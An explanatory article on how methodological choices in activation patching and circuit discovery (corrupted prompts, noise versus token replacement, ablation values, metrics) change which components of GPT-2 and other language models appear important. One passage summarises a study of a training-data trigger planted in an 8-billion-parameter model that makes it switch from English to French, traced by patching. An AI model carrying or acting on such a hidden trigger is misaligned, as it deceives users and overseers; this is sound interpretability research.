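# Methodological choices in activation patching and circuit discovery that change conclusions

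## How activation patching works and where the choices enter

Activation patching tests which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores some of its internal values, called activations. The researcher then runs the network on a different input and overwrites part of that run with the stored values. If the output changes, the overwritten part carried information that the behaviour depends on. Circuit discovery uses many such tests to identify a circuit, a small sub-network that supposedly performs most of the computation for one task. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow.

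The idea behind activation patching came from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect travels by each route. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They illustrate the method with a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, and the analyst wants to know how much of the drug's total effect runs through it. In a language model, a single neuron can play the aspirin's role. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure how much of that change runs through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the nurse sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes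 on the man sentence.

Even this small experiment requires choosing how to alter the input, what to overwrite, and how to measure the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed that these choices tended to differ between papers. When they varied the altered input and the output measure on published tasks, they sometimes identified different components as important. This is awkward because people interpret such results as claims about the model.

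### What is inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running total, the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Layers communicate by reading from the stream and adding to it, while the stream itself does no processing.

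An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the streams of some tokens and writing to the stream of another. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, so it can use information from earlier tokens only after attention heads have moved it to that position. The model then converts the final stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the experiments below, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, which gives 144 heads and 12 MLP layers to search.

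Patching is practical because each component's output is one term in a sum. A researcher can replace that term and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the answer is "Paris". The corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", alters the input so that the answer changes to "Rome".

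1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores the activations of every component under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component the researcher replaces the activation with the one stored from the clean run. All later layers then compute from the altered value.

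If "Paris" becomes much more likely in the patched run than in the corrupted run, the chosen component carries information that helps produce "Paris". The researcher repeats the patched run for each head or layer to map their effects. This method is called denoising, because it puts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt and checks which ones make "Paris" less likely.

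A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Raw changes in it are hard to compare across prompts, since the clean and corrupted runs may lie close together or far apart. Zhang and Nanda therefore divide by the gap between them:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

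In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a gap of 7. A patch's effect is the change in the corrupted run's logit difference divided by this gap, so 0 means no change and 1 means the patch fully restored the clean result. Patching one attention head raises the logit difference from −3 to −1.6, an effect of 1.4 / 7 = 0.2. Patching a late MLP layer raises it to 3.3, an effect of 6.3 / 7 = 0.9. Patching a different head lowers it to −3.7, an effect of −0.1, so this head's clean activation pushed the output further towards "Rome".

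These values can add up to more than 1, as 0.2 and 0.9 do, because they are not shares of a total. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a late component's stored activation comes from a run in which every earlier component was also clean. Restoring that activation can therefore restore the earlier components' effects along with the late component's own.

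The choice of prompts also limits which components patching can detect. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero, however much the model needs it, because patching replaces the activation with an identical one. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" hold several pieces of information: the sentence is in English, it concerns the Colosseum, and it states a fact about a location. Changing the landmark keeps the language and sentence type the same, so patching doesn't reveal the parts of the model that handle them.

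### From single patches to a circuit

To turn a map of effects into a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. Nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and edges connect one component's output to another's input. Each component's input is a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so edges also skip layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

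Patching a node changes the input to every later component, while patching an edge changes the input to only one. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used this distinction to study the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. To test whether MLP layer 10 contributes to the answer directly, they corrupted only its connection to the logits and left its contribution to layer 11 untouched. A node patch would have combined the layer's direct effect with its indirect effect through layer 11. The technique they used, path patching, also works on a chain of several edges.

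A circuit is a subset of nodes or edges that researchers claim carries out a given task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They deliberately make the definition depend on the method, because the resulting circuit varies with the graph, the rule for selecting edges and the measure of success.

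According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers usually find a circuit by first choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, a metric and how finely to divide the model. They then patch repeatedly, working back from the output. They look for the components that affect the output directly, then the components that affect those, and so on towards the input. They remove any connection, or edge, whose corruption changes the metric by less than a threshold they set. Conmy and colleagues automated this pruning in an algorithm called ACDC, which kept 68 edges for the Greater-Than task, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients instead of patching each edge.

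The circuit left after pruning is a proposal. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which typically patches one component at a time, from confirmatory patching, which replaces many activations at once to check that the proposed circuit covers the task. One way to confirm a circuit is to ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations to remove the information they carry, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour.

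### The circuit for indirect objects

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for indirect object identification (IOI), described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and S1 and S2 mark the first and second occurrences of his name. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by inserting random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored IO above S 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but the average probability of IO was only 49%.

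A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues reported that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement roughly this algorithm.

It starts at S2, where duplicate token heads attend to S1 and write a signal that the name has occurred before and at which position. Induction heads produce the same signal indirectly. Previous token heads copy the identity of S1 onto the token after it, and the induction heads attend from S2 to that token. Induction heads were already known from other work to complete repeated sequences (after "A B … A" they raise the score of "B"), but their use as pointers to an earlier position was new.

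S-inhibition heads bring the signal to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They attend to S2, and their output reduces the name mover heads' attention to either occurrence of "John". Name mover heads attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. With S1 and S2 suppressed, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO. Negative name mover heads attend the same way but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of "Mary"; Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little to moving IO to the output, but ablating the regular name movers causes them to take on that role.

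Much of the evidence came from path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in this study. They corrupted each head's direct connection to the logits, using prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply for three heads (the name movers) and rose sharply for two (the negative name movers). When the team ablated all the name movers together, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%. Another round of path patching showed that other heads had started to do the copying. The circuit includes the eight of these backup heads with the largest direct influence. Patching one head at a time in the intact model would not have shown what the backup heads do, so the circuit's membership depends on which experiments someone thought to run.

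To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with its mean over the three-name prompts. The circuit then reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, though other kinds of ablation give considerably different figures. They also used their account to design prompts that should make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeats, then repeating the correct name should make it less accurate. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model scored S above IO 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. These results are decent support for the duplicate-detection part of the account, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could, with enough effort, have found such sentences without the circuit.

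The published circuit contains only attention heads because Wang and colleagues considered only attention heads as possible nodes. They left the MLP layers running in all their main experiments. Those layers matter too, since GPT-2 small cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is ablated.

Another recurring task in this literature is docstring completion, in which a four-layer model without MLP layers has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

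### Six choices and a metric

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break the design of an ablation experiment into six choices:

1. Granularity: how finely the researcher divides the model, whether into layers, attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons or still finer features.
2. Component type: whether the replacement happens at a node, at an edge or along a whole path from input to output.
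3. Value: what goes in, which may be zeros, a mean, noise or an activation from another input.
4. Token positions: whether the replacement covers every position in the prompt or only specific ones.
5. Direction: whether the replacement destroys the signal in a clean run or restores it in a corrupted one.
6. Set: whether the researcher replaces the activations of the circuit or those of everything outside it.

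Interpreting a patching result requires knowing both the direction of the patch and the set of components patched, as well as the metric. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it omits the backup heads, it may reproduce the behaviour well by itself, but the model may also perform the behaviour when the circuit is ablated.

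Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies on these six points and found that no two matched. Besides the studies above, the seven include *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), on where models store facts, and *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), on how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

| Study | Date | Granularity | Component | Value | Token positions | Direction | Set replaced |
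|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | April 2020 | heads, neurons | node | another input | all | denoising | circuit |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | February 2022 | layers | node | another input | specific | denoising | circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2022 | heads | path (search), node (test) | mean | specific | noising | all but the circuit |
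| Conmy and colleagues | April 2023 | heads, MLPs | edge | another input | all | noising | all but the circuit |
| Docstring study | 2023 | heads | node | another input | specific (search), all (test) | noising | all but the circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | May 2023 | heads, MLPs | path | another input | all | noising | all but the circuit |
| Nanda and colleagues | December 2023 | heads, MLPs | path | another input | specific | noising | all but the circuit |

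Miller and colleagues list the docstring study in their summary table as restoring clean activations inside the circuit, but in their appendix they describe it as ablating everything outside the circuit. The docstring row here follows the appendix. The seven combinations differ under either description.

Hanna and colleagues differ only slightly from Nanda and colleagues, in how they treat token positions. Other differences are larger than they look in the table, because a single study may change methods partway through. For example, Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit with activations from individual three-name prompts and then tested it with means, so the search and the test removed slightly different information.

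The studies also used different metrics. Vig and colleagues used the ratio of two probabilities, and Wang and colleagues used the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues mainly used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over all next tokens is from another. Hanna and colleagues subtracted the total probability of wrong years from that of right ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that existing faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits. A circuit that scores 90% in one of these studies is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 80% in another.

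By 2026 it was fairly standard to warn that circuits depend on the dataset, metric and prompt pair. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites this as a known problem and adds checks for stability across samples.

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues worked on GPT-2 small, and the docstring model had four layers. The largest models in the seven studies were GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and Pythia 2.8B in the work on athletes. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again uses the IOI task on GPT-2 small, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Two other 2026 papers apply patching to somewhat larger models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language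 Models* includes Gemma 3 12B, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* includes OLMo-2-13B. These are still far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and how much the choice of settings matters at that scale is mostly unknown.

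## Choosing the corrupted input

As the landmark example showed, patching only finds components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Changing one word can be enough to test something different. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two prompts that name the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country. Patching between them finds the components that select which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves, but misses those that only identify the landmark.

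### Corrupting the IOI prompt

The IOI task shows this well, since each prompt has three names that a researcher can change separately. In the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". Here are four ways to corrupt it:

| Change | Corrupted prompt | Answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 becomes IO | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | which name is the indirect object, and its position |
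| The two names trade places throughout | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| S1 and IO become other names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to | no single answer | the names themselves |
| All three become other names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | no single answer | everything to do with the names, including the repetition |

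Replacing S2 leaves the opening clause unchanged, so a component that only stores "the second name is Mary" has the same activation on both prompts and scores zero. The replacement changes which name the sentence repeats, and the heads that detect the repeat and pass it on carry that difference.

Swapping the two names throughout the prompt changes the answer, but the answer is still the second name. A component that encodes only the answer's position therefore scores zero, though it could score highly when S2 alone changes. Running both versions takes little extra work and helps distinguish information about the answer's position from information about which name it is.

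When S1 and IO become other names, "Mary" no longer appears anywhere in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda describe this version as tracing where the model processes the values of the names. It also removes the repetition, since "John" appears only once, but restoring the repetition signal by itself can't bring "Mary" back. If a clean S-inhibition head steers the name movers towards the second name in the sentence, they will attend to "Bob". Only a component whose clean activation contains "Mary" can do much to raise the score for "Mary".

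Wang and colleagues replaced all three names with three unrelated names to remove the repetition too. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over such prompts would have preserved the repetition. Reusing the same templates keeps the grammar. However, a head that responds to this corruption could be carrying a name, a position or the fact that a name repeats, and the result doesn't show which.

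### Noise or a similar word

A researcher can corrupt a prompt by adding noise to it instead of writing a second prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced this technique. Zhang and Nanda's version adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens (the vectors that the tokens become on entering the model). The numbers are drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The alternative, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement, replaces the key tokens with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

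Noise is convenient because researchers don't have to find a matching replacement word. But a noised embedding doesn't correspond to any word and is unlike anything in the model's training. If the model then behaves strangely, patching may measure that unusual behaviour as well as the behaviour under study. The amount of noise also matters, because the model can recover the right answer when the noise is slightly reduced.

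Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted S2, either by replacing it with IO or by adding noise to its embedding, and then patched the clean output of one attention head at a time into the corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. In the results below, 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero.

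| Metric | Detected under both | Only under token replacement | Only under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

With the logit difference, the two methods disagree about only one head, the duplicate token head 3.0. With the other metrics the gap is wider, and noise no longer detects S-inhibition head 8.10 or head 9.9, the only name mover that either method had found. All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but both methods missed most of its 26 heads. The corruption changed which heads came out as important, but with the logit difference the change on this task is fairly small.

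### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than remove information, and they offer three observations in support.

Under noise, with probability or KL divergence as the metric, restoring the clean output of head 0.10 appeared to make the model worse, although earlier evidence indicates that it is a duplicate token head and helps with the task. The head never appeared harmful under token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda plotted its attention under noise, its usual attention from S2 to S1 had largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly.

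Zhang and Nanda also found that the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on IO on clean prompts. Token replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the two names' roles. Under noise, the attention splits, with 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. Zhang and Nanda interpret this split as a sign of disruption, but an intact mechanism might also divide its attention about equally between the two names, because noise on S2 hides which one the sentence repeats. Replacing S2 with a third name would help distinguish these explanations, since it also removes the repeat but keeps the prompt made of real words.

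The third observation, which is harder to dismiss, comes from restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads. These outputs carry the signal for which name the name movers should avoid, so restoring them should bring it back. Doing so brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 under token replacement, slightly past full recovery, but only to 0.49 under noise. The name movers' attention also did not return to normal under noise, so something else was evidently still wrong in that run. Zhang and Nanda speculate that further corrupted information reaches the name movers by other routes, and they call their evidence tentative.

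Noise did worse on the Greater-Than task, in results averaged over 300 prompts. Token replacement changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. With the logit difference as the metric, it identified five heads, four of which Hanna and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues had also found by more elaborate methods. Noise identified eight heads, only three of which token replacement also identified. On docstring completion, noise again gave a longer and messier list. Even so, heads 3.0 and 3.6 in the last layer, which move the argument name to the output, appeared under both corruptions and all three metrics, usually with the largest effects. A very strong component may well show up even when the corruption is poorly chosen.

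*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. The model's developers had planted a trigger in its training data, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. When the researchers corrupted the trigger with noise, the model's output in 6 of 10 test cases contained degenerate text such as repeated characters and fragments of code. They then repeated the core measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of random common words such as "the" and "of".

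Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last token and measured how much of the switch to French came back. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two corruptions agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The heads that assemble the trigger in the next few layers still have to read from the corrupted positions, and the team argues that noise leaves nothing usable there. They conclude that all their structural claims hold under either corruption, which seems right for the late layers but less clear for the early ones. They compared only five layers, and the gap at layer 3 suggests that a good part of the trigger's information may reach the last token earlier than the noise results implied.

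The difference can be starker for images. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) studied two models that answer questions about images. Adding noise to the image made only the last MLP layers look important. When they instead used pairs of images that differed in one concept, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass, the early and middle layers stood out. They judge the paired images more reliable, partly because earlier studies had also found middle layers to matter. That argument is slightly circular, though it helps that images altered by a generative model gave similar results to the curated pairs.

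### Which tokens to corrupt

In the IOI experiment, the choice of which word to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, they found at most one of the three name movers, 9.9, and always missed 9.6 and 10.0, even though name movers write the answer. They then left S2 unchanged and corrupted S1 and IO, again on 500 prompts. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric now detected all three. The exception, token replacement with probability as the metric, found only 9.9.

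With the logit difference, noise and replacement now identified the same five heads: the three name movers and the two negative name movers. The S-inhibition heads, three of which had stood out when S2 changed, no longer appeared. Moving the corruption from S2 to the other two names dropped four of the seven heads that token replacement had found and added two, while switching from replacement to noise on S2 had added one.

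Both lists are correct. The S2 version found heads that signal which name to choose, and the other version found heads that carry the chosen name to the output. Neither experiment alone supports calling its result "the important heads for IOI". Together, the two lists contain only nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit, so changing the corrupted tokens can't replace path patching and the other tests used to find that circuit.

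### Where token replacement falls short

Noise gives a much sharper peak in the middle layers than token replacement for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but not for arithmetic in GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two worked arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the final problem, either with noise or by drawing new ones, and patched single MLP layers at the last token. Replacement gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of four, and the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda say they do not regard results from noise as inflated or illusory in general, and they describe the sensitivity to corruption as rather unpredictable. So we can't correct an old result obtained with noise by simply adjusting it downwards.

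Token replacement also requires the two prompts to line up token by token, because patching copies an activation from one position to the same position in another run. A single word can take up several tokens, and a replacement with a different number of tokens shifts everything after it. Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts come in 145 pairs of equal length, and for Greater-Than they discarded any year that the model did not split into two two-digit tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied how models recover from four kinds of damaged input, but could patch only replaced words and misspellings, because deleted words and inserted distractors changed the number of tokens. It also excluded any replacements and misspellings that changed the length.

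This kind of filtering narrows what a result covers. The circuit for single-token names may differ from the one for longer names, and the experiment can't show whether it does. When no aligned replacement exists, Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback.

### Two counterfactuals for multiple choice

A corrupted prompt that changes one chosen fact is also called a counterfactual. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses two counterfactuals on multiple-choice questions, where a model has to work out which option is right and also produce that option's letter. The simplest prompts state that an object is white, ask for its colour, and list "(A) white", "(B) grey", "(C) black" and "(D) brown". One counterfactual swaps the correct option's letter with another letter, so "white" keeps its place in the list but is no longer A. The other swaps the correct option's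 text with another option's, so "white" moves to a different letter.

Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, where the model has just finished reading it. After a swap, the clean activation could reasonably go after either the option that now has the same text or the option that now has the same letter. The scores below are the fraction of the clean answer's logit that patching restored.

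| Model | What the counterfactual swaps | Patched by matching text | Patched by matching letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | letters | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | text | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | letters | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | text | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In Llama, patching by letter restores almost everything when the counterfactual swaps the options' letters, but the same kind of patch gives only 0.18 when it swaps their text. A test with swapped letters alone would therefore suggest that the activation after an option can be moved along with its letter. In Qwen, switching from swapped letters to swapped text raises the result from 0.72 to 0.91. Wong and colleagues suggest that in Llama these activations depend heavily on the surrounding text, so one taken from an option with different text does not fit. Whatever the reason, conclusions about what the model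 stores at this point in the prompt depend on the choice of counterfactual.

A second experiment, unlike the first, gave the same pattern with both counterfactuals. Wong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the model's chosen letter from the residual stream, then patched only the part of the stream that the classifier reads. This had almost no effect at the end of the list of options and a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. The choice of corruption therefore changed the conclusion about what the earlier positions contain, but not about where the decision takes effect. The experiments patched the residual stream at chosen positions, so they don't show whether the choice would also change which attention heads appear important. Wong and colleagues leave that question to future work.

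Studies still commonly use one counterfactual per task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for instance, uses three-name prompts for IOI and changes the option symbols for multiple-choice science questions. Using a single counterfactual makes scores comparable, but the Llama and Qwen results are a good reason not to assume that changing the text would reveal the same circuit as changing the letters.

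### Choosing and testing a range of corruptions

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and broad ones for confirming. They illustrate exploration with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words at random, patching can identify the head and the neuron but doesn't show what each depends on. Replacing only "Nobel" in one set of prompts and only "Peace" in another helps separate their inputs.

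It therefore makes sense to first list what the model could be using, then write a corruption for each item. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does roughly this for a task where the model applies stated rules to facts. Changing and patching the content of a rule locates heads that read it, while patching the token just before the rule locates heads that select which rule to apply.

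In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how models count letters in prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". They corrupted the prompts by changing the word (to "ada"), the letter (to "p") or both. They found no attention head that specialises in carrying letter information to the answer. Using several corruptions makes this negative result much more convincing, because a single one might have left the relevant information unchanged.

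The prompts need checking before patching. If the corrupted prompt barely changes the output, there is little to restore, and dividing by the tiny gap between the clean and corrupted results inflates every score. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt and its logit difference fell by more than 0.5 on the corrupted one. Because their models did little better than chance at counting, the pairs that passed may not be typical. It also helps to read some of what the model writes after corruption, as Kulumba and colleagues did, because a score alone won't show that the output has turned into fragments of code.

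Corruptions can be compared fairly only if the metric and the detection rule stay fixed. Heads that appear under every corruption are the safest to report. A head that appears under only one isn't necessarily an error. The change in that prompt is the first clue to what information the head carries, as with the name movers when S1 and IO change. If one corruption is noise, a second run with ordinary words in the same positions gives some idea of how much of the result comes from the noise.

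To confirm a whole circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, which for IOI means changing all the names. If a circuit built from narrow corruptions fails this test, one likely explanation is that the model relies on something that none of those corruptions changed.

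## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

After choosing the prompts, a researcher must choose a value to replace an ablated activation. This value determines how much information the ablation removes, and therefore which components appear necessary for the task.

### What each kind of ablation deletes

Suppose a component outputs 11 on IOI prompts where the indirect object comes first and 9 on prompts where it comes second. Its output is then a constant 10 plus a part that depends on the prompt, either +1 or −1.

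| Method | Replacement | Value in the example | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | 0 | everything, including the constant part |
| Mean ablation | the average activation over a set of reference prompts | 10 | whatever varies across those prompts |
| Resample ablation | the activation from another prompt | 9 or 11 | whatever differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that harms the model's predictions least | found by training, perhaps 10.2 | whatever varies across the task's prompts |

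Later components were trained on inputs near 10, so 0 is an extreme value for them rather than a neutral one, and the damage it does may have little to do with the names in the prompt. Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled, partly because both keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both also preserve whatever the reference prompts have in common, so the researcher can study a narrower task. The choice of prompts determines what they have in common, as with the three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used to remove the repetition.

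Resample ablation can also insert information. Miller and colleagues saw this most clearly on a task that asks Pythia 2.8B which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. With resampling it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so gave the model evidence for a wrong answer. On IOI, too, resampling tends to give the published circuit lower scores than means do.

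### A compiled model with a known algorithm

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether an ablation gives the wrong answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

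The compiled model has two layers, but the program doesn't use the first attention layer or the second MLP layer. The four remaining nodes are the input, the first MLP layer, the attention head in the second layer, and the output. The disagreement is about the direct edge from the input to the attention head. This edge carries information about both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

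An edge can carry both the characters in an input and their positions to an attention head that needs only the positions. Resampling the edge from another input changes the characters but keeps the positions, so the output doesn't change and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions too, so the head lacks information it needs and the edge has to be in the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested their own method, ACDC, and two other automatic discovery methods on X-Proportion and a second compiled model. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can remove while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each node matters. All three methods resample activations or approximate doing so, but Conmy and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. None of the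 methods fully recovered that circuit. On X-Proportion they could hardly have done so, because the circuit contained an edge whose resampling has no effect.

Miller and colleagues redefined the ground-truth circuit as the edges that resample ablation requires, and ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring then all recovered it perfectly. They had also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rank edges instead of nodes, so the new ground truth may not fully explain the results for those two methods. ACDC already worked on edges, so it gives a clearer test of the new ground truth's effect.

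Both answer keys are valid, but they differ on whether working out each character's position is part of the task. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that mechanism for granted and asks how the model picks the name. I would add that, under zero ablation, an edge may seem necessary either because it supplies information or only because removing it pushed the model into an unfamiliar state.

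### Optimal ablation

The sports example shows that an ablation can do damage by deletion, which removes information the model needed, and by spoofing, which inserts information that misleads it. Li and Janson build their method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* on separating the two. If the component in the invented example outputs 11 and the replacement is 9, later layers lose the right signal and also receive the opposite one. A spoofed value may also conflict with what the rest of the model has computed from the actual prompt, which can make later activations incoherent.

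Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect deletion alone. They ask how well the model could have performed without the component, which leads them to choose the most favourable replacement that contains no information about the current prompt:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ has the fixed value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between the two. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

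Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so they can at best tie with it. Random resampling draws a different value each time, so its expected loss is an average over the losses of those values, which can't be lower than the loss of the best single value. Since all these methods remove the same information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss to spoofing.

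They then ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. The table compares optimal ablation with the alternatives. A matched prompt is the same sentence with its three names changed, while a random prompt can be any other IOI prompt. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts (1 is perfect agreement).

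| Replacement | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

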